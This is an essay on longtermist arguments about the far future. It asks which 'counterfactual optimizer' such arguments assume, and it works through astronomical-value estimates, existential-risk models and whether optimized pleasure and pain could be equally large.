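# Choosing the right counterfactual optimizer in arguments about far future outcomes

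## What does it mean to call a far future optimized?

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter a great deal morally, perhaps more than all their other effects. Much of the case for it is based on how large the future could be. The future could last far longer than human history so far and extend far beyond one planet, so it could contain vastly more of whatever makes lives good or bad. Value on that scale is called astronomical value.

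Arguments about far future outcomes often rely on the conditional that if the reachable universe were optimized for happiness, it would contain vastly more happiness than all of history so far. There is a matching conditional about suffering. Because both use the passive "were optimized", a reader can accept them without asking who does the optimizing, what they are after, what tools they have, or who else wants the same galaxies. Whoever or whatever does the optimizing is the argument's counterfactual optimizer. It is counterfactual because people who make the argument claim only that things would go a certain way if it existed, not that it does exist.

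*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead 2013) makes a more careful argument with the same gap. It argues that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, and that if so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. Some actions open to humanity would, in expectation, shift the path of its descendants by more than a ridiculously small amount. Therefore what matters most, in expectation, is to do what is best for that path. (Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives counts the same as saving five for certain.) Beckstead grants that every step needs more defence, and the step from survival to value needs a good deal, because we can't estimate the value of a trillion years without assuming something about what our descendants do with them.

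Simon Knutsson (2017), a philosopher who works on the ethics of suffering, asked what "optimized" meant in a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. The essay compared the pleasure and the pain that ideal hardware could produce from the same energy. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, the word "hedonium", for matter arranged to yield the most pleasure, comes from Shulman's essay, which also defined "dolorium", the equivalent for pain. In his reply, Knutsson mainly objected to the units, but he also asked, "Optimized by whom?" Did Shulman mean something "realistic in the sense of sufficiently likely to occur in the future", or merely something "physically possible in our universe"? Knutsson raises these questions in passing and does not answer them, but they apply well beyond Shulman's essay.

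### Three optimizers

A physically possible optimizer is limited only by the laws of nature and the resources within reach. It doesn't have to fund research or deal with other agents.

A technologically likely optimizer has the means and purposes that a future civilization would probably have, if we ignore rivals. Purposes matter as much as means, because a civilization might know how to make hedonium but not want to.

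A strategically likely optimizer is one that would probably still hold the resources after competition, bargaining and conflict. It may be a different agent with different purposes, rather than a weaker version of the technologically likely optimizer.

Knutsson separates only the likely from the possible. For convenience, this section also divides the likely into technology and strategy, because they call for different evidence. What a civilization could build and would want to build depends on engineering and moral psychology. Whether the people who want it keep control of the galaxies depends on war, trade and selection. Someone could therefore be right about the engineering and still be badly wrong about who would keep control.

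The three definitions are also compatible. A world government with mature technology, no rivals and a settled wish to maximize happiness would come close to meeting all of them. The dispute is over how probable that is. Other benchmarks are possible. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, uses a "best feasible future", set at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Because this benchmark depends on which futures are likely, it need not reach the physical ceiling.

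### Agents and processes

Strong optimization can happen without anyone planning it. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any of a much larger set of starting points, and that keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls back down if it is pushed partway up the side. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom could carry the ball over the barrier. Flint counts both cases as optimization and the robot's as the stronger, because the system with the robot withstands more kinds of interference.

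Flint contrasts this with an earlier definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which optimization means that part of the world ends up in a state that ranks high in some agent's preferences and would have been unlikely to arise by itself. Flint's definition is broader because it doesn't require an agent. It seems the better one for the far future, since whatever shapes the long run may have no preferences at all. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the spread of farming as a precedent, a trend that had no aims of its own even though every farmer did. Farmers got more food from the same land, so they became more numerous and tended to win the fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers.

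A process can also produce a very rare outcome. Few of the possible ways to shape metal result in something that flies, and only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings. Yet Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that human designers achieved flight, and that natural selection produced it more than once. So an outcome isn't necessarily improbable just because nobody is aiming at it. But we have no reason to expect the outcomes of natural selection to be good. Selection produced wings because they help animals leave descendants, and it would have done so whether or not flying was pleasant.

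The robot and the ball also differ in a practical way, which Flint calls retargetability. A few small changes to the robot's memory would give it a different goal, but no microscopic change will make the ball roll somewhere else. If the comparison carries over, a future controlled by agents could change course because someone persuaded them, while one controlled by a competitive process could change course only if the conditions of the competition changed. The analogy is loose, since real agents can be very stubborn, but it suggests that the two kinds of future call for different remedies.

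Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* draws a further distinction that helps explain why the choice of optimizer is so hard to settle. A selection process, such as a search algorithm, tries many options, evaluates each one and keeps the best. Natural selection is a powerful example. A control process, such as a missile's guidance system, gets only one attempt. One can judge a selection process by comparing its output with a random pick from its options, but judging a controller requires comparing its path with paths it never took, and somebody has to decide which of those count as possibilities. Competition inside a civilization looks like selection, but the history of the whole civilization happens only once, and from that angle it is a control problem. So there is no ready-made list of alternatives for measuring how far a future fell short, and people who choose different lists will report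 different shortfalls for the same future.

### Happiness and suffering in vast amounts

Besides an optimizer, the arguments need a way to compare populations of different sizes. They usually use the total view in population ethics, which ranks outcomes by the summed well-being of everyone who ever lives. On this view, adding a happy life increases the value of the world just as improving an existing life does, so two galaxies of equally happy people are worth twice as much as one. On a critical-level view, an extra life makes things better only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, and Forethought notes that a future full of happy but very short-lived beings might then have negative value. On the total view, the same future with the same optimizer would be extremely good.

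Suffering can add up in the same way. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) gives two definitions of an s-risk, or risk of astronomical suffering. The absolute definition is an event that would cause an astronomical amount of suffering, far more than has existed on Earth so far. The relative definition requires the amount to be significant compared with expected future suffering. The relative definition is awkward here because its threshold depends on how much suffering one expects, which in turn depends on which optimizer one has in mind. The absolute definition is more stable, so it is the better one to use here.

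An s-risk can occur without anyone intending the suffering. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) separates suffering that somebody intends from suffering that is a by-product of other goals, and both from suffering in nature with no powerful agent involved. Dolorium is therefore only the extreme case. An s-risk can also occur without civilization failing. Baumann allows for a future in which humanity fulfils its potential by its own lights and suffering on a huge scale is useful to it.

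How much weight all this deserves is a moral question, and the views that give it the most are called suffering-focused. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, describe them as giving "a foremost priority to the reduction of suffering", usually severe suffering rather than discomfort. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most such views are pluralistic and allow that other things matter too.

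### A formula for the value of a future

One piece of bookkeeping makes it easier to see where an optimizer enters:

V = R × (s1·e1 + s2·e2 + ...)

V is the value of the future and R is the quantity of resources the optimizer holds. Each s is the share of those resources that goes to one use, so the shares add up to 1. Each e is the value-efficiency of that use, the value it yields per unit of resources. The best possible use has a value-efficiency of 1, a worthless use has 0, and uses that produce suffering have negative values.

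Suppose R is 100 units of resources, and each unit put to the best use is worth 1. A perfect optimizer puts everything into the best use and gets 100. A mixed society puts 5% into the best use, 94% into ordinary uses worth 0.01 per unit, and 1% into something that causes intense suffering, worth −1 per unit. Its total is 5 + 0.94 − 1 = 4.94, so the suffering outweighs the value of all the ordinary uses. The mixed society has the same resources and technology as the perfect optimizer, and it loses about 95% of the value only because of how it uses them.

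These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 0.01. If ordinary uses were worth 0.5, the mixed society would score 51, and the gap between the likely and possible outcomes would be about a factor of two. Forethought gives a reason to favor the lower figure. The very best uses of resources plausibly yield far more value per unit of resources than almost any others, much as wealth and scientific citations are heavily skewed today. Anyone who doubts this analogy should expect the choice of optimizer to matter less on the positive side.

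The formula also rests on two assumptions. The first is that each parcel of resources adds value independently of the rest, which Forethought identifies as a feature of views on which value is linear in resources. On a bounded view, where value has a ceiling, one could not simply multiply by R. The second is that pain can be subtracted from pleasure, though Knutsson doubts anyone knows how to do this.

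The three optimizers differ in what they put into it.

| Optimizer | R | Shares (s) | Efficiencies (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | Everything within reach | All to the best use | The highest that physics allows |
| Technologically likely | What it can reach and cares to use | Follow its purposes | What its technology can manage |
| Strategically likely | What rivals and wars leave it | Include defence, expansion and concessions | Near zero for arms, negative for threats it carries out |

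Suppose the mixed society acquires enemies. War destroys a fifth of the resources, so R drops to 80. Armaments, which have no value in themselves, take 29% of what remains. The best use keeps its 5%, and carried-out threats raise the share that goes to suffering to 2%, which leaves 64% for ordinary life. V falls from 4.94 to about 2.9. If the suffering share were 6%, at the expense of ordinary life, V would be slightly below zero, even though nobody had become especially cruel and 94% of the remaining resources still went to things that are harmless or good.

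A positive V can also hide an s-risk. Forethought estimates that civilization could affect 20 billion galaxies. If the mixed society held them all, its 1% would be 200 million galaxies' worth of suffering. That would clearly be an s-risk on the absolute definition, yet V would still be positive. Someone with a suffering-focused view might count each unit of suffering ten times, which would change V from 4.94 to −4.06. The perfect optimizer's 100 would stay the same because it includes no suffering. A classical utilitarian and a suffering-focused one can therefore agree about the physically possible optimizer of happiness but disagree about whether the likely future has positive or negative value. On the strictest suffering-focused views, no amount of happiness makes up for severe suffering, so the two terms should not be added together.

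Baumann credits David Althaus with a way of separating the two sources of disagreement. One ratio expresses how a person would trade suffering against happiness in principle, and another expresses how much of each that person expects the future to contain. The choice of optimizer affects the second ratio but does not determine the first.

Calculating the expected value then requires a probability for each optimizer. If the perfect optimizer has a 1% chance and the mixed society comes about otherwise, the expected value is about 5.9, of which only 1 comes from the perfect optimizer. If its chance is 10%, the expected value is about 14.4, of which more than two thirds comes from the perfect optimizer.

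## How much of what physics allows would a likely civilization reach?

Estimates of astronomical value usually start from the most that a civilization could do with the resources within its reach. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes the best-known calculation of this kind, estimating how many lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it, so every second of delay wastes some of what future people could have lived on.

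The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10^13 stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). With advanced nanotechnology, a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could power 10^25 simulated minds, and the supercluster could power 10^38 at once. If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 10^29 lives per second.

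Bostrom repeats the calculation for biological people because some readers will doubt that anyone will ever simulate a mind. He assumes that an average star could sustain 10^10 people, a little more than the Earth's population today. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would mean over 10^13 fewer lives.

The stars, the seconds and the length of a life are the same in both versions, so the whole gap comes from putting 10^25 minds around a star instead of 10^10 people, a factor of 10^15. The two published figures seem to differ by a factor of 10^16 because of rounding. In the formula for the value of a future, the resources R stay fixed and the assumed technology changes the value-efficiency. Someone who thinks simulated minds would feel nothing should set the value-efficiency of those minds to zero and keep only the smaller figure, which counts biological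 people.

Bostrom's optimizer doesn't quite reach the limits of physics. He mentions another estimate, of 10^46 lives lost per century, but doesn't rely on it because it assumes that a civilization could put all the entropy now being lost to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing. His own figure uses only technology whose feasibility others had already argued for in some detail. He is much less cautious about what the civilization would choose to do. He assumes that it would use every star in the supercluster to support people, and that their lives would be worth living because a civilization able to settle a supercluster would probably be able to provide at least minimally good conditions. A technologically likely optimizer would also have to want to use its abilities this way, which his argument doesn't establish.

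Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions are unlikely to change the date of settlement by more than decades. He therefore estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of what humanity could become.) Much of the later debate is about whether this comparison still holds once we account for how likely different futures are.

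### Reaching other galaxies

Bostrom stopped at the supercluster because it was big enough to make his point. He notes that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that no other civilization will have settled parts of it before we arrive.

Distance may not be much of an obstacle. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilization spread across many stars could launch a project to settle the entire reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and resources. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) describe in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* how a civilization could use the resources of one solar system to send colonizing devices to nearly every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. The whole process would take eons, but the investment in each new system would be small and brief. A civilization that starts earlier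 can reach more of the universe.

If this is right, the resources needed for expansion give us little reason to expect a likely civilization to hold much less than the physical maximum. It might still hold less because it doesn't want more, or because somebody else got there first. What it wants could depend on its theory of value. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the parts of an intergalactic civilization will eventually lose all contact with each other. This doesn't matter to anyone who cares about the happiness of the people in each place, for whom more galaxies are still better. But a civilization that values knowledge shared by all its parts has much less reason to go far beyond its home supercluster.

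### Would it pay to wait?

How much computation a civilization can get from its resources may also depend on when it uses them. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy (Landauer's limit), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. A computer can avoid most erasures by running its operations reversibly, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors.

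The universe's background radiation is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and will level off near 10^-30 degrees in around 1.4 trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues therefore argued that energy saved until then could be used to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it could today. On their account, a civilization that wanted to maximize computation would expand early, secure its raw materials and then go dormant until the universe had cooled. They also offered this as a reason why we see no aliens.

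Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that the argument is wrong about which resource computation uses up. The scarce resource is negentropy, which measures how far matter is from a uniform, run-down state, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. Suppose a civilization owns a hot lump of matter and a cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasures and put the waste into the cold lump, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on the initial temperature difference between the lumps, not on the temperature of the sky. The process is also reversible, so the civilization loses nothing by running it now instead of waiting.

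On this account, waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all accessible matter and fully exploited it. Bennett and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized the original reasoning fairly, and their objection relies only on textbook thermodynamics. They find a large gain from waiting in a simplified model of that last stage, but doubt that a realistic model of the universe would show the same gain. The factor of 10^30 is therefore a poor assumption to include in an estimate of what the future could hold.

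Both sides also need an optimizer that securely controls its territory. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the sleeping civilization has solved its internal coordination problems and can defend its volume of space against others for more than a trillion years. Bennett and colleagues argue that the cooling sky gives a civilization an extra incentive to seize as much of the universe as it can, including matter that is already run down. A technologically likely optimizer could follow either plan, but it is much less clear whether a strategically likely one could.

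### How many people could there be?

Counting lives over the whole future, rather than lives lost per second, requires guessing how long civilization will last. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses six scenarios from work by Toby Newberry. "Digital life" here means conscious minds that run on computers.

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
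|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The figures for lives per century are carrying capacities. They estimate how many people a place could support, and a civilization might choose to have far fewer.

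Greaves and MacAskill don't assign a probability to each row, because they think the largest scenario that anyone takes at all seriously will determine the expected number. A 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives, whatever happens in the smaller scenarios. A 50% chance that nobody lives in the future only halves the expected number. By contrast, a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years contributes 100 times as many expected lives as a certain future of 10 billion people per century for a million years.

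They adopt 10^24 as their main estimate and say that any reasonable figure must be substantially higher. They also test their argument on 10^18 and 10^14 because they don't want it to depend entirely on tiny credences in speculative futures. The 10^18 figure corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence in the biological Solar System scenario and none in anything larger. The 10^14 figure is the first row of the table.

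Whether spending on the far future does more good than spending on the near term can depend on which estimate of the number of future lives one uses. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for near-term good is antimalarial bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. By their calculations, $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids would add 300,000 future lives on their main estimate, 0.3 on the low one and 0.00003 on the lowest. For pandemic preparedness, the figures are 200 million, 200 and 0.02. The lowest estimate, 10^14 future lives, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about as long as other mammals last. On that estimate, bednets do more good per dollar than either, though only slightly more than pandemic preparedness. Of the options they give for further spending, only work on risks from advanced AI still does better than bednets, at 100 lives per $100. They acknowledge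 that they have no hard quantitative evidence for this figure, which comes from their own cautious guesses about how likely a catastrophe is and how much a billion dollars would help.

### What constant risk does to a long future

Suppose that some risk of extinction returns every century. David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows that this can make reducing the risk worth surprisingly little, even when the future has no fixed end. He starts from a simple model that he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value v, each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then the value of each coming century multiplied by the chance of surviving it and all the centuries before it:

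V = v(1−r) + v(1−r)^2 + v(1−r)^3 + ... = v(1−r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1−f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f·r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1−r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. So the value of the cut is

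f·r × v/r = f·v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on r. When r is high, the cut is more likely to save the world, but the world it saves doesn't last as long, and the two effects balance exactly. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human existence, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, which is a great deal of value but not an astronomical amount.

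If the cut is measured in percentage points, it is worth less to those who think risk is high. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2%, but only 0.05v when it is 20%. Thorstad also considers an action that lowers the risk in every future century. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

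Readers will probably want to drop the assumption that every century has the same value. Future centuries might have more people, living better lives. Thorstad lets the value of a century grow in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, or to its square or cube. With 20% risk per century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v, 4.5v or 60.5v, where v is the value of the present century. With 0.2% risk and cubic growth, it is worth about 75 million v. So the model can produce astronomical values, but only when growth is fast and risk is low.

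### Would anyone fill the space?

If settlers move outwards in all directions at a steady speed, they fill a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, and value might grow with that volume.

Thorstad doubts that the likely population would look anything like this. He cites demographic models that project a shrinking human population, and he says more resources no longer quickly lead to more people. Even a spacefaring population would have to be very single-minded to keep expanding in every direction for many centuries. The expansion would also have to begin soon, because when risk is high, a distant population boom adds little to the value of surviving this century. If he is right, estimates based on carrying capacity, such as 10^10 people around a star, are poor guides to how many people will actually live, because people may not want to move to every place that has room for them.

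This is a good objection to reading a capacity as a forecast, but the demographic evidence gives it only limited support. That evidence concerns biological humans who choose how many children to have. We can learn little from it about minds that someone could copy, and it was never meant to cover millions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg's result also matters here, because if launching the settlement project takes relatively few resources, a determined minority that has them might be enough, even if the rest of the civilization doesn't want to expand. So I would treat population decline as a reason to lower the probability of a very large future, perhaps by a lot, but not to rule one out.

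### A yearly chance that it all comes undone

Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, combines settlement and risk in one calculation and asks when spending on the far future does more good than a good use of the money today. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries yields about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on reducing existential risk does good only if it changes whether civilization still exists a thousand years from now.

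Even then the difference may not last. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilization that the money saved. Or, had humanity died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. In both cases it no longer matters what the million dollars did. Tarsney gives such cancelling events a constant yearly rate r, and the expected value of the spending is

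p × ∫ (E + S·n(t)) · e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the amount by which the money raises the chance of surviving the next thousand years. E is the yearly value of civilization on Earth, S is the yearly value per settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t, which grows roughly with the cube of time. The last term, e^(−rt), is the chance that no cancelling event has happened yet. It shrinks exponentially, so it eventually outweighs the cubic growth of n(t), however small r is.

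Tarsney mostly picks numbers that are unfavorable to longtermism. To estimate p, he supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if it worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labor, so p is 2 × 10^-14. He assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light, although he finds Armstrong and Sandberg's case for speeds above nine-tenths convincing. He also assumes that an average star supports 300 million people living much as people do now.

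With these numbers, reducing existential risk is the better option if r is below about 0.000135 per year. If humanity never leaves the Solar System, r must be below about 0.000000012 per year, or roughly one in a million per century. Tarsney considers the first threshold plausible but far from certain, and the second extremely demanding. A constant risk of 20% per century is about 0.0022 per year, roughly sixteen times too high even with space settlement.

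The thresholds depend heavily on his other choices. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the Solar System came to hold 100 times as much value as today, the threshold without interstellar settlement would rise to 0.006 per year. The assumed technology also matters, since replacing the 300 million people around each star with Bostrom's 10^25 simulated minds multiplies the value per star by more than 10^15.

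The rate r matters even more. Over much of the range, dividing r by ten makes the spending about 10,000 times more valuable, because civilization lasts longer and spreads further in the extra time. But at one cancelling event per 100,000 years, 99% of the value still arrives within about a million years, long before anyone could settle the supercluster.

Nobody knows r, so Tarsney also considers spreading our credence over its possible values. If we give space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance and, given settlement, Bostrom-style technology a one-in-a-million chance, spending on existential risk comes out at least 1,000 times better than spending on public health. A reviewer told him that the probability of such technology might be as low as 10^-1000, which he found overconfident. But he is uneasy about the result because it depends on tiny probabilities of vast futures.

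### Could the danger pass?

Thorstad's result depends on risk staying high. Many people who think that risk is high today also think it will fall. Their view, called the time of perils hypothesis, is that humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to manage them, but will be fairly safe if it gets through the next few centuries.

Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the astronomical value of reducing risk, and he works out what it would take. Let the dangerous period last N centuries with risk r, after which the risk drops to a lower level q. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

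f·v·[1 − (1−r)^N] + f·r·(1−r)^(N−1) × v(1−q)/q

The first part is at most v. The second is the value of a safe future multiplied by how much the action increases the chance of reaching it. Suppose r is 20% and f is a tenth. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, the action is worth 160v. If the risk falls only to 1% per century, the action is worth 1.6v. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the action is worth about 0.1v for any of the later risk levels he considers, because humanity almost certainly won't survive that long.

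He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

So the dangerous period has to be short, and the period after it has to be very safe. Thorstad finds the usual arguments for this weak. One is that settling other planets protects against a disaster on any single one. That helps with asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts natural risks at about one in ten thousand this century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Engineered diseases could travel between planets with people. Another argument, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less to gain from further consumption. Thorstad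 replies that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to leave global safety to each other.

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, offer a different reason to expect risk to fall. They draw on theories of international relations to argue that the world will probably come under a common system of governance. This could be a dense union of institutions rather than a single state, as long as it makes war between states much less likely, has accepted authority to settle disputes and makes cooperation easier.

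They find predictions of such a system in three schools of thought that disagree about most other things. Realists think that states mainly seek security, and some of them think nuclear weapons make it too dangerous for states to go on without a common authority. Constructivists emphasize ideas and identity. One of them, Alexander Wendt, argues that people and states struggle to be recognized as equals and that only a world state can guarantee this recognition. He guesses that a world state will take about 200 years to form. Liberals expect trade, shared institutions and democracy to reinforce each other until war becomes practically impossible. Trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022.

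Thorstad had already considered global unity and thought its benefits would be limited. He reasoned that a country's incentive to prevent extinction grows with its share of the world's population. China has about 17% of the population and the United States about 4%, so a world government would have roughly six times China's incentive and 24 times America's. Jebari and Adler respond that other effects of a common system are more important than the change in incentives. It would remove the wars and arms races that create much of the danger, and it would let countries cooperate against pandemics and other shared threats.

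This is a good answer to the incentive calculation, and it gives the hypothesis a mechanism it lacked. The prediction itself is less certain. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, thinks that states will never peacefully submit to institutions that serve as tools of the powerful, and Jebari and Adler leave liberals to answer that objection. They also say it's difficult to predict how far the risk would fall, though Thorstad's model is very sensitive to that. They claim only that their argument makes the following centuries, and perhaps millennia, more likely to be survivable. A risk of 1% per century would give humanity about ten thousand years on average. If Wendt's 200 years is right and risk then falls to that level, cutting today's 20% risk by a tenth is worth 1.6v. To reach astronomical value, we would need reasons besides the curb on competition between states to expect civilization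 to be safe for millions of years.

### From a ceiling to an expectation

An upper bound on what physics allows can prove that the stakes could be large. If the accessible resources could support only a few more centuries of people, the future could not have astronomical value under any assumption about the optimizer. Bostrom's calculation rules out that possibility, even for biological people in a single supercluster.

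A calculation of what physics allows can't prove that the stakes are large in expectation, because it doesn't include a probability. Greaves and MacAskill try to supply one by asking whether we would be more surprised to learn that civilization had spread across many solar systems or to win the lottery. Most people would probably be more surprised to win the lottery, so it is hard to defend being nearly certain that settlement won't happen. But this only supports a decent probability of some settlement. The largest estimates in their table require a civilization that fills the galaxy to capacity and keeps it full for ten trillion years. That could be far less likely, and the lottery comparison doesn't show how much less.

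A large expected future also doesn't guarantee that anything we do now has astronomical value. In Thorstad's simple model with a constant risk of 0.01% per century, the future is worth 9,999 centuries, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only a tenth of one century.

A count of possible lives also doesn't measure how good they would be. Losing Bostrom's 10^38 minds by delaying settlement is bad only if their lives would be worth living. If the average life were even slightly worse than no life at all, the same number would be a reason not to settle the supercluster.

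## Could optimized happiness and optimized suffering be equally large?

How good or bad those lives could be depends partly on how much pleasure or pain the available energy can produce. Carl Shulman addressed this question in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, the 2012 essay that introduced hedonium and dolorium. He imagined computers that could run minds on far less energy than a brain needs.

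Shulman defined H as the number of units of pleasure, or "hedons", that hedonium yields per joule of energy, and D as the number of units of pain, or "dolors", that dolorium yields per joule. He wrote, "By symmetry, my default expectation would be that H=D."

If he is right, a classical utilitarian, who counts a unit of pain as exactly as bad as a unit of pleasure is good, should think a galaxy of dolorium exactly as bad as a galaxy of hedonium is good. Many people will find that hard to accept, because most of us can imagine pains, such as burning to death, that no pleasure we know of comes close to matching. Shulman answers that this difference comes from how animals evolved, and that we shouldn't expect it in designed hardware.

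### Why pain might be stronger in animals

Pain and pleasure evolved because they got animals to do things that helped them leave descendants. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that an animal can lose its chances of reproducing much faster than it can gain them. A few moments in a fire can eliminate all the offspring it would otherwise have had. A meal or a mating makes less difference per second, since starving takes weeks and a single mating produces few offspring on average. If an animal can expect four more offspring and each mating adds a tenth of one, a fatal injury loses forty times as many as a mating adds, so it makes sense that the pain of injury is more intense than the pleasure of sex.

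Our pleasures are also limited. How much we enjoy food depends on how hungry we are, and boredom and tolerance weaken most other rewards. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a designer could loosen these limits and build minds whose pleasures are as good as the worst torments are bad. They treat bliss beyond what a human brain can feel as more speculative.

The premise about animals is open to dispute. Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022), considers whether winning great power and fathering many children might gain more than death loses. He doesn't find this convincing, because such success takes continual effort and a single death ends everything. Corns's *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018) rejects the general principle that bad things affect us more strongly than good ones. By contrast,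 Adam Shriver's dissertation, *The Asymmetry Thesis*, argues that the science makes most ways of treating pleasure and pain as symmetrical in well-being implausible. But that science is based on evolved brains, which Shulman thinks are unrepresentative.

Shulman's evolutionary explanation removes a reason to think that D is larger than H, but it doesn't show that they are equal. Similarly, if we don't know which of two runners is faster, we should give them even odds of winning, but we shouldn't predict a tie. Vinding's complaint that Shulman never justifies the words "by symmetry" seems fair.

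Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, offers some of the missing support for rough equality by comparing what a mind does when it suffers with what it does when it is happy. In each state, the mind judges its situation bad or good, learns to avoid or repeat what led to it, and plans how to end or prolong the feeling. Most of these processes seem to use the same mechanisms with the opposite sign. A few differences, such as the hormones involved, are differences in kind, but Tomasik doubts that they make up most of what matters. He doesn't measure how much energy happiness or suffering needs.

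### What is a unit of pleasure?

Knutsson's main objection is that nobody has explained what H and D count. Suppose someone asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We could call a unit of fear a "fearon" and a unit of pride a "pridon", and ask how many of each a joule can produce, but we couldn't answer without knowing how much fear makes one fearon. Knutsson thinks hedons and dolors have a similar problem, though he doesn't claim the cases are exactly alike.

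People weigh pleasure against pain all the time, which helps in comparing the two, whereas they rarely have to weigh fear against pride. Knutsson (2016) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of enduring intense cold on a mountain's summit to see a sublime view. If the view is worth the cold, the pleasure is in some sense greater than the pain.

H = D requires much more than comparisons like this. To add up the feelings of different individuals, we would have to place them all on one ratio scale, with a true zero, so that one amount can be twice another, as with length. Suppose Ann's suffering is twice as great as the happiness of each of Ben, Chloe and Diana. The total is −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the group contains more happiness than suffering. If we know only that Ann's suffering is greater than Ben's happiness, we can't tell whether the total is positive or negative. According to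 Knutsson, economists widely reject this kind of measurement, while philosophers tend to be somewhat more optimistic.

Ole Martin Moen, one of the optimists, argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension. Brain research gives this view mixed support. *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* found only one region whose activity tracked the whole range from unpleasant to pleasant. Other regions represented either positive or negative feeling. A meta-analysis discussed in *Expected Valence Predicts Choice in a Recurrent Decision Task* found little evidence for either a single system running from unpleasant to pleasant or two independent systems. These results are only weak evidence against Moen's view, because several brain regions could jointly represent one dimension, and a designer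 needn't copy the human brain.

Even with a single dimension, someone has to decide where pain ends and pleasure begins. Tomasik discusses a simple learning program that receives rewards between 0 and 1. If 0.5 is neutral, the program's best experience is as good as its worst is bad, so H = D for this program. If 1 is neutral, everything short of a perfect reward is suffering, and H is zero. Over a fixed lifetime, the program would make the same choices either way, so we couldn't find the neutral point by watching its behavior.

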